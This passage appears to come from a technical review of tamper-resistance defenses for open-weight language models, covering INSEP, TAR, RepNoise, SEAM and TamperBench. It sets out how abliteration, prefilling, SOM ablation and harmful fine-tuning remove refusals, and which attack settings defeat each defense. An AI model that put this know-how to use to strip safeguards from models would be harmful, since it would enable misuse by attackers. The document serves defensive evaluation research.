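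The attacker's estimate became less stable, but not useless. Brugere and colleagues repeatedly estimated the refusal direction, using a different set of 300 prompts per group each time. The average cosine between estimates was 0.99 in the undefended model. In the defended models it was about 0.8 and varied widely, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. If the errors in separate estimates are unrelated, an average of 0.8 implies a cosine of about 0.9 between a typical estimate and the true difference in means. With most estimates, the attacker could then remove most of the remaining difference, so the instability alone doesn't explain why the model kept refusing. Refusal probably relies on something else.

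### Does the remaining separation help an attacker?

If refusal still depended on the whitened direction, removing that direction should make the defended model comply. The researchers tested this by abliterating Llama-3.2-1B along either direction, using the same layer, strength and prompts for both. StrongREJECT harm scores were as follows:

| Direction removed | Undefended | With INSEP |
|---|---|---|
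| Difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

Removing the whitened direction raised the undefended model's harm score from 0.08 to 0.395, so the attack can succeed. It failed on the INSEP models even though their whitened direction still separated the prompts almost perfectly. On the undefended model, the whitened direction was also the weaker target, despite being the slightly better separator. Brugere and colleagues found that it already separated the groups at the first layer of the untrained model, before the network could have computed much about whether to refuse. They conclude that it tracks the prompt's content, such as its topic and wording, and that a model can keep representing content without leaving its refusals open to removal.

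Research on other concepts supports the distinction between what a classifier can detect and what drives a model's behavior. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared ways of finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Difference in means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, but its directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a classifier can pick up a feature that only correlates with the concept, or one that later layers never use.

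Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They trained a linear classifier to predict truth from the model's activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to identify the features the classifier relied on and those the model's answers were sensitive to. The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the classifier and 1% for 16 random features. Removing the classifier-only features changed the classifier's output far more than removing the shared ones did, but changed the model's answers less.

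The study covers one model and one task, and the classifier's features still had about six times the effect of random ones. The features a classifier can detect are therefore weak evidence about causes, but still relevant.

The whitened attack on INSEP is informative, but its failure doesn't prove that the remaining separation plays no part in refusal. The attack removed one direction at a time, and refusal might depend on the same information through several directions. The test also didn't cover directions between the two it compared. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places the difference in means and the best linear separator at opposite ends of a continuous family, in which one setting controls how much the spread of the activations counts. An attacker could try many values of that setting and keep whichever direction reduces refusal the most.

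### What each part of the loss contributed

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with individual parts of the method removed. The table gives harm scores under three attacks and the share of responses an automatic judge found coherent.

| Version | Standard ablation | SOM ablation | Heretic | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 99.0% |
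| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 100.0% |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 99.3% |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 99.1% |
| No prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 99.6% |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 99.6% |
| No term for harmless answers | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 58.7% |

Removing the separability term raised harm under standard ablation from 0.052 to 0.381, more than removing any other term did. But the model trained without it was still much less harmful than the undefended model. The behavioral terms alone accounted for 0.42 of the total reduction of 0.75, and the separability term for the remaining 0.33. This split depends on the order in which one adds the terms, but it shows that INSEP's resistance to ablation doesn't come entirely from hiding the refusal direction. Removing the prefilling term, which simulates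 no weight edit, also raised harm under standard ablation, to 0.270. Practice at refusing after a compliant opening seems to make refusal harder to ablate.

The results under SOM ablation are better evidence for the separability term, because the loss does not simulate this attack. Training with the behavioral terms alone raised the harm score from 0.197 to 0.391, and adding the separability term lowered it to 0.076. Under affine concept editing, however, the separability term made no clear difference, with a harm score of 0.037 without it and 0.053 with it.

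Adversarial prompt selection contributed less than one would expect from its role in the method. Random selection gave slightly less protection under standard ablation and no less under Heretic. Brugere and colleagues also tried random selection without the separability term. The harm score under standard ablation was 0.430, slightly worse than with adversarial selection, and they took this as evidence that selection matters by itself. But in their published algorithm, the selected prompts affect the weights only through the separability term, so with that term switched off the difference may well be chance. For comparison, Heretic's harm score against the full method was 0.076 in one set of training runs and 0.171 in another.

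The model in the last row of the table is damaged. It has the lowest harm under all three attacks because many of its responses are broken, whatever the request.

The search for better INSEP settings shows how a developer could release a weaker model by choosing the one with the best search score. That score counted harm under affine editing and prefilling, the two attacks that the separability term barely affects. The top-scoring model had a harm score of 0.048 under affine editing but 0.308 under standard ablation, six times the default version's score. The model with the third-best search score had harm scores of 0.030 under standard ablation and 0.025 under Heretic.

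Brugere and colleagues also tested a rule that stops training once harmful and harmless prompts are no more separable at any layer than they would be with randomly shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, stopping there usually didn't worsen results much. On Mistral-7B, it gave clearly worse results than the full 150 steps, so robustness can keep improving after separability has fallen to chance level. This may be because the rule also cuts short the behavioral training.

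### Attacks on other tokens and directions

INSEP reduces separability at the last token of the prompt, but an attacker can estimate a direction from other tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that the activation at the end of the prompt mainly encodes a shallow refusal signal rather than the harmfulness of the request. Reducing separability there might therefore leave a usable contrast at other tokens.

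The protection carried over to neighboring tokens, though unevenly. Brugere and colleagues ran a difference-in-means attack at each of the last five tokens of Llama-3.2-1B's prompt. At the trained token, the harm score was 0.039 with INSEP and 0.453 without it. The most successful attack used the token before it, where the score was 0.128 with INSEP and 0.763 without.

Evaluating INSEP only at the token it was trained on would have understated the worst-case harm. Weight edits limited to that token reached a harm score of at most 0.146, but when standard ablation, affine editing and SOM ablation could each search over layers and all five tokens, the worst case on the same base model rose to 0.328. The undefended model scored 0.795 under this searching attacker, so training INSEP on one token still cut the harm score by more than half. Training it on all five tokens lowered the worst case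 under the same attacker to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

INSEP is also weaker against attacks that use local directions. Averaged over all eight base models, SOM ablation had a harm score of 0.113 against INSEP, compared with 0.080 for standard ablation and 0.081 for Heretic. It was the strongest of the five attacks on four of the eight models. Heretic was the strongest attack on every undefended model, but it builds its edits from differences in means, so INSEP removes much of the information it relies on. The gaps between the attacks' scores under INSEP are small in absolute terms, and SOM ablation scored 0.418 without a defense.

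The attackers' prompts overlapped with INSEP's training pool, which could have made these results look better than they should. To check, the researchers also estimated the direction from CatQA, a benchmark not used in training. Ranking accuracy along the new difference in means rose to 0.65, so harmful and harmless prompts were less thoroughly mixed when the prompts were unfamiliar. The attack still produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

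The comparison of seven defenses did not include an attacker who optimizes a direction on the defended model. Such an attacker would not need a difference between averages and could search directly for an edit that makes the model comply. Brugere and colleagues also describe an attack, which they did not run, that uses optimal transport to match both the average and the spread of harmful activations to those of harmless ones. That attack could exploit differences in spread that remain after training has brought the averages together.

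The omission matters because repeated re-estimation remained a challenge for every defense Muhamed and colleagues tested, though they did not test INSEP. INSEP recomputes the direction throughout training, which may prepare it for an attacker who does the same. But that attacker also changes the weights between estimates, and INSEP's training never simulates those changes.

### Which part was fitted?

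The fall in ranking accuracy from 0.997 to 0.488 greatly exaggerates how similar harmful and harmless prompts became. Over the default 150 steps, $d'$ along the difference in means fell to about one-seventieth of its original value. The best linear classifier's separation, measured on the same scale, fell only to a quarter, from 18.63 to 4.67. Most of the drop in the metric was therefore specific to the direction that the loss targeted, and it is not evidence that the model no longer distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

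INSEP nevertheless reduced harm under the weight edits tested, including attacks that the loss did not simulate, such as removing the whitened direction, SOM ablation and using directions estimated at untrained tokens. Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score did not fall. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 8.7% with INSEP, while Phi-4's rose from 10.3% to 21.7%. INSEP did not protect against harmful fine-tuning.

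It is harder to say how well separability predicts this resistance, because the behavioral terms provided much of the resistance and the classifier tests cover only one small model. Mistral-7B would be the most useful model on which to repeat those tests. With INSEP, its harm score was 0.318 under standard ablation and 0.373 under affine editing, well below the undefended 0.720 and 0.628 but several times higher than on most of the other models. If separability on Mistral-7B stayed high, the training failed to reach its target and a stronger version might help. If separability fell as far as it did on Llama-3.2-1B, a model can score almost perfectly on this metric and still lose much of its refusal under the attack that the metric describes.

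## Do tamper-resistance losses hold when the attacker departs from the simulated attack?

INSEP did not protect against harmful fine-tuning, and ART alone had no measurable effect on it. Some defenses train against a simulated version of this attack, so resistance to the simulation is both the metric and the loss. Real attackers can use other data, other settings or no fine-tuning at all, so the value of such a defense depends on how well it protects against attacks that differ from the simulation.

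### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to keep a model refusing harmful requests after an attack on its weights. In most of their experiments, though, they used it to keep a model from recovering hazardous expert knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

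Training begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that its activations on each token of hazardous text pointed toward a random vector assigned to that token. For refusal, they relied on the model's existing safety training. The main phase then repeats four steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the weights on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
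2. At several points along that run, compute the tamper-resistance loss on harmful text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
3. Compute a retain loss, which is low when the original weights still handle harmless text well.
4. Update the original weights to lower both losses.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

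where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after simulated attack $a$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting harmless text $x$, and the last term keeps the activations on that text close to those of the model with the initial safeguard, $\theta_0$.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would require tracing how each change in the original weights alters all the later steps of the attack. TAR uses the same shortcut as ART, which is to compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. Even so, training involves 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 rounds of 64), and the researchers needed eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

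The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. An obvious candidate is the negative of the attacker's own loss, so that training makes harmful text improbable for the attacked model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that with this loss, the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps and then stayed low. If the attacker's loss over four steps were 40, 2, 2 and 2, the average would be 11.5, the same as for a defense that held the loss at 11.5 throughout, but the attacker would end up with a working harmful model. Capping the loss did not solve the problem.

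The researchers switched to an entropy loss. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of its steps. For refusal, they used a DPO loss, which favors refusals over harmful answers.

### Noise and self-destruction

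Representation noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, obstructs fine-tuning without simulating it. Its central loss pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward Gaussian noise. Schematically,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = D\left(p_\theta(\mathbf{h}\mid\text{harmful text}),\ \mathcal{N}\right)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\mathcal{N}$ is the noise. Representation Rerouting compares each activation with its own earlier value, whereas RepNoise compares the activations as a group with random ones. If the harmful activations no longer carry usable information, an attacker should have to teach the model that material again. The loss can reach its minimum on the training texts, however, without showing how many steps of fine-tuning would restore what it hid.

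The self-destructive model (SEAM), a 2025 defense by Wang and colleagues, makes the attack harm the attacker. Kuo and colleagues give its main loss as the cosine similarity between two gradients, one for the loss on harmful answers and one for the loss on harmless answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \cos(\mathbf{g}_h, \mathbf{g}_b), \qquad \mathbf{g}_h = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta; y^-), \quad \mathbf{g}_b = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta; y^{\text{ret}})$$

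Minimizing it turns the gradients against each other. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make harmful answers more probable changes the loss on harmless answers to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta\,\mathbf{g}_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\,\mathbf{g}_h\cdot\mathbf{g}_b$$

If the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposite directions, a training step that lowers the harmful loss raises the harmless one, so the model loses general ability as it becomes more harmful. SEAM adds a term that makes harmful answers unlikely and another that preserves refusals.

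The trap is complete only at a cosine of $-1$. Suppose that both gradients have length $g$ and that training brings their cosine to $-0.5$. If an attacker trains on equal amounts of harmful and harmless data, each step follows $-(\mathbf{g}_h+\mathbf{g}_b)$. To first order, each loss then falls by about $0.5\eta g^2$, so the attacker gains both harmful and general ability. A cosine of $-0.5$ would look like a good score, yet an attacker could avoid the damage by adding ordinary text to the training data. The calculation also holds only near the released weights, because the gradients change as the attacker moves away.

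### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their biosecurity model in 26 ways and their chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24 ways each. The attacks varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and data, and by default each ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions. It includes LLMU, an unlearning method that was the strongest after attack of the four rival methods in the main comparison. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

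| Domain | Undefended | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

These results show a gain outside the simulation. Two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used a dataset absent from training, and others used optimizers that the simulated attackers did not have, but the average attacker still recovered little. Longer simulated attacks also made the model resist real ones for longer. However, the training reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across the three domains.

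The tests still stayed fairly close to the simulation. All six simulated biosecurity attackers updated every weight, using the same optimizer and batch size and one of two learning rates. Of the 26 test attacks, 24 also updated every weight. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, although this method is popular and takes little compute. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's robustness varied against these adapter attacks and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

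An average over 26 attacks can easily hide such a weakness, but robustness depends on the worst case. If 24 attacks left the model at 32% accuracy and the two adapter attacks raised it to 70%, the average would be about 35%.

During development, the researchers found and closed one such gap. An attack that combined a stretch of ordinary training with one of hazardous training recovered 58.7% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. After they added a 64-step version of it to the simulation, the 500-step version recovered 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It is also evidence that TAR had not generalized to that attack before training on it. Developers also cannot patch weights that people have already downloaded.

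TAR's protection comes partly from damage to the attacked model. When fine-tuning fails to recover the hazardous knowledge, it also leaves the model with low accuracy on ordinary subjects. In one ablation without the initial safeguard, the attacks lowered the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 47.3% to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that this damage is the attacker's problem, but it can also affect ordinary users whose training data happens to contain some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean economics texts did work, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and on biosecurity questions by only two points.

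The gain for refusal was much smaller. The researchers fine-tuned each model for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, using five combinations of settings. HarmBench's jailbreak prompts then succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to misuse with prompts alone. The jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against it and 14.7% against the undefended model. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

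The two representation defenses did worse under the same fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8% for a rerouted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is above the undefended figure, and from 18.8% to 74.5% for a RepNoise model. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B, so this test has no proper undefended baseline for it.

### Small changes to the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the durability claims for RepNoise and TAR. Changing the random seed, the training program, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data could reverse the conclusion that a safeguard had held. None of these changes requires a new kind of attack, and an attacker might make any of them by accident.

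Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed some of the criticism and traced two of the problems to errors in their own procedure. One error involved the random seed that determines the order of training examples during fine-tuning. They thought they had varied the seed, but a component of the Hugging Face software had replaced their choices with a default, so their test attacks used only orderings that the simulated attackers had also used. After they corrected this, the outcome of 1,000-step attacks depended on the ordering, while protection at 500 steps remained consistent for nearly all the attacks. The table above shows their recalculated results, averaged over three seeds.

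The other error was that the supposedly harmless data for the retain loss contained a good deal of hazardous material. Training therefore preserved some of what it was meant to suppress, and attackers could exploit this weakness with prompts alone. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data, retrained the models with the same settings and no longer observed the weakness.

The ordering error explains how the original evaluation could be misleading despite dozens of attacks run in good faith. The permitted attacks $\mathcal{A}$ include every ordering of the data, but the tests sampled only from the simulated set $\mathcal{S}$. Adding more optimizers and learning rates could not reveal this gap because every variant had the same ordering error. Most of TAR's protection at 500 steps remained after the correction, which limits the criticism.

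Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers confine their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that they have tested rigorously. Others have since attacked TAR with variations on fine-tuning, including Zhang in the 2025 MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Kuo and colleagues cite the Qi and Zhang studies as evidence that these safeguards are brittle. Later experiments have directly tested a separate question, whether a patient attacker can outlast the defense.

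### Attackers who skip the fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues questioned the assumption behind all of these defenses that an attacker needs fine-tuning to make the model harmful. Pretraining already exposes a large model to plenty of dangerous material. If safety training only teaches the model to withhold that material, an attacker can remove the refusal without changing the rest of the model. They therefore tested SEAM and TAR with abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves gradient steps. The threat model in the TAR paper covers only fine-tuning, but anyone who has the weights can also abliterate the model.

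Attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after abliteration, come from the researchers' main comparison on three sets of harmful requests:

| Benchmark | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration on the first two benchmarks. Its trap works through the attacker's gradients, and abliteration doesn't use gradients. The abliterated SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% before the attack, so the attacker still had a competent model.

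TAR did considerably better, although its exact results are uncertain. The main comparison gives TAR 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. A second table, which varies the number of abliteration attempts, gives 68% and 77% for what the researchers describe as the same full search. Both tables give 26% on BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies. The one on HarmBench is large enough that TAR resisted the attack according to the first table but mostly failed according to the second. Even the higher figures are below those for the undefended model.

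These rates use the best-of-96 scoring described earlier, which favors the attacker. An attacker could instead try fewer variants, chosen in advance on other prompts. With a single variant chosen this way, abliteration succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests against SEAM and 30% against TAR. On HarmBench, one variant reached only 8% against SEAM, but five reached 90%.

Prefilling was weaker on this model. With one fixed opening, the success rate on AdvBench rose to 7% for SEAM, 13% for TAR and 10% for the undefended model. A small Qwen model with SEAM answered 34% of BeaverTails requests after prefilling, compared with 27% for the undefended version, even though SEAM had cut the rate without an attack from 30% to 1%. Against TAR, abliteration succeeded 16% of the time on the smallest Llama model and 76% on a Gemma model of similar size.

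Kuo and colleagues think TAR did better because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behavior more strongly than SEAM's loss does. In their plots of activations after abliteration, harmful and harmless prompts were also farther apart in the TAR model than in the others, and they infer that a good safeguard needs to distinguish the two. INSEP is based on the opposite reasoning. A two-dimensional plot of a few hundred prompts is weak evidence for either view. The TAR model had also lost a lot of general ability, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its low harm scores may reflect damage.

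The comparison is also limited because Kuo and colleagues trained both defenses themselves, and their version of TAR simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. A full-strength TAR might resist abliteration better, or damage the model more.

They also ran a fine-tuning attack of the kind these safeguards are meant to stop, using 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from a movie-review task. The attack's success rate on the undefended model was 76.6%. TAR lowered it by 26 points, while SEAM, RepNoise and two other defenses, Vaccine and Booster, lowered it by about 1 to 20 points. Even against harmful fine-tuning, four of the five defenses provided modest protection at best. Adding ART, described earlier, strengthened TAR against both kinds of attack.

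*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) similarly argues that robustness to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations much more easily than they can fine-tune it.

### TamperBench

Most of these studies tested only a few attack settings, so their results may reflect the chance effects that Qi and colleagues exposed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to choose the settings and tested nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks were forms of harmful fine-tuning, including one in French and three that taught the model to respond to a particular jailbreak phrase. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, which can weaken refusals by accident. The ninth was the attack on input embeddings that had overturned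 the early claims for rerouting.

For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers used the search program Optuna to try 40 combinations of learning rate, training length and other settings. They kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that merely break the model. Without it, the search would have selected a version of Qwen3-8B that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would have been of little use to anyone. Picking the best of 40 noisy scores slightly overstates the strength of each attack, for defended and undefended models alike.

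All 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with weights released by the defenses' developers, so faulty reimplementation cannot explain their results. After malicious attacks, the models defended with ReFAT, Representation Rerouting or latent adversarial training (LAT) refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

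The remaining two defenses kept some benefit. CRL, which uses contrastive learning to group harmful representations together, lowered average harm from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless text, but average harm after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks that the researchers had tuned to remove refusals, it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

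TAR's gain came with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, the released model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended one scored about 45%. It sometimes wrote out an answer without giving the required letter, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. Because the limit on lost ability is relative to each model's starting point, an attacker working on TAR also started from a much less capable model. The released TAR is partly a damaged model of the kind described earlier, although its higher refusal rate looks like a real gain.

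Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three base models. Booster, CRL and two others stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still allowed scores of 0.70 or more after malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

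Defenses did help against a weaker attacker. In another experiment, the researchers limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. They tuned two defenses against the best such attack they could find, then searched again for new attack settings. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration still scored at least 0.82. The protection held only within a small attack budget, much as one would expect from a defense that simulates a short attack.

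### What is a higher cost worth?

Developers of these defenses do not usually claim that they are unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance makes misuse harder at first but that attackers can eventually get around it, so they see it as a supplement to other measures. They also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a safeguard which takes real effort to remove helps to meet it. In their experiments, longer simulated attacks made the model resist for longer, which suggests that developers could increase robustness by using more computing power. Qi and colleagues agree that making attacks harder is a worthwhile aim, but warn against over-reliance on current methods.

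The argument is sound if the defense raises the cost of the attacker's cheapest option. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of attack $a$ and $h$ the level of harm that the attacker wants. The cost of misusing a model is then

$$C(\theta) = \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}:\ H(\theta,a)\ge h} c(a)$$

Making one attack harder doesn't raise the minimum effort needed to break the model if an easier attack still works. Even if SEAM makes fine-tuning impractical, an attacker who can abliterate the model with a few hundred prompts doesn't need to fine-tune it. TAR is better evidence for these defenses, because it resisted some fine-tuning and also lowered the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 85% to 26%.

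Attackers also differ in skill and patience, which makes partial protection more valuable. TamperBench's weak attack resembles customers fine-tuning a model on a company's own servers, where the company screens their data. Only a little harmful material gets through, the company can limit the number of training steps, and nobody outside has the weights. Booster's reduction from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B could matter a lot in that setting.

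A defense that stops most attackers from unlocking an open-weight model protects less than its success rate suggests, because one skilled attacker can publish an unlocked copy for everyone else to download. The relevant measure is the effort the most capable willing attacker must make once, spread over all later users. The developer must weigh that effort against the loss of ability that every honest user bears from the first day. TAR lowered MMLU by 12.6 points in the biosecurity experiments and removed more than half of the MMLU-Pro score in the model that Hossain and colleagues tested.

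## Does resistance to harmful fine-tuning last when the attacker trains longer?

An attacker may be able to overcome a model's tamper resistance just by training longer, without changing the data or the method. Zloczower and colleagues tested this with a check from research on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues had recommended in 2019 that evaluators double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack gets no stronger, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

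A developer could simulate longer attacks, but this would take far more training steps than the attacker needs. If each of TAR's 750 simulated attacks lasted 3,375 steps instead of 64, to match the real attacks in Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, the total would be about 2.5 million steps. The attacker runs 3,375 steps once and can decide to train longer after seeing the released weights.

### Two strategies and four kinds of loss

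A useful attack has to make the model harmful and keep it capable, so a defense can try to prevent either result. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, by which result they try to prevent. Of the fifteen, twelve use anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three (SEAM, CTRAP and SDD) use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behavior but tries to ruin its general ability as it does so.

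The researchers also found that the fifteen training objectives reduce to four templates. Each template starts with an ordinary alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, then adds protection against a limited set of future changes.

The robust-basin template trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs its weights or activations:

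$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted disturbances and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on harmless tasks. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations within a fixed bound while the model is trained to refuse. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) disturbs the weights and emphasizes the group of examples on which the model currently does worse. If fine-tuning moves the model further than $\Delta$ allows, the model reaches states that the loss never covered.

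The information-removal template tries to delete what an attacker would build on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) - \beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it makes those answers less probable. $R_{\text{purge}}$ is low when activations on harmful text carry little usable structure, and RepNoise lowers it by pushing those activations toward noise. The loss acts on the representations that exist during defense training and does not prevent an attacker from training new ones.

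The look-ahead template is the general form given earlier, in which the developer simulates an attack and penalizes the attacked model. Booster simulates one harmful step of length $\rho$ and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For a short step, that drop is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|}\right) \approx \rho\,\|\mathbf{g}\|, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

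so Booster mainly makes the harmful gradient small near the released weights. This may not hold an attacker there for long. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the weights can still move a normal distance per step until they reach a steeper region. The same template can also serve self-destruction. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue.

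The coupling template adds a term that ties harmful progress to general damage, without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c,\mathcal{D}_h) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of harmless examples and $\mathcal{D}_h$ a set of harmful ones. SEAM sets the harmful and harmless gradients against each other. SDD (self-degraded defense) works through the data, by training the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker who wants relevant answers has to undo that habit, and the developers intend this to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

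| Template | Defenses | Future change that the training covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | A bounded disturbance of weights or activations |
| Information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | Reuse of representations present during the defense training |
| Look-ahead | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) | A simulated attack of one or more steps |
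| Coupling | SEAM, SDD | Updates that follow the harmful gradient while the trained link lasts |

Some placements are debatable. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote, which trains against weight changes generated by a second network, under the robust basin but also discuss it as a look-ahead defense. A more serious objection is that protection can last longer than the attack the developer simulated. TAR, for instance, simulated 64-step attacks but resisted nearly all of its developers' 500-step attacks. The templates give a reason to expect resistance to wear off but don't predict when.

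### Training for 3,375 steps

To find out, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. The defenses Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning represent the robust basin, Booster and CTRAP represent the look-ahead template, and SDD represents the coupling template.

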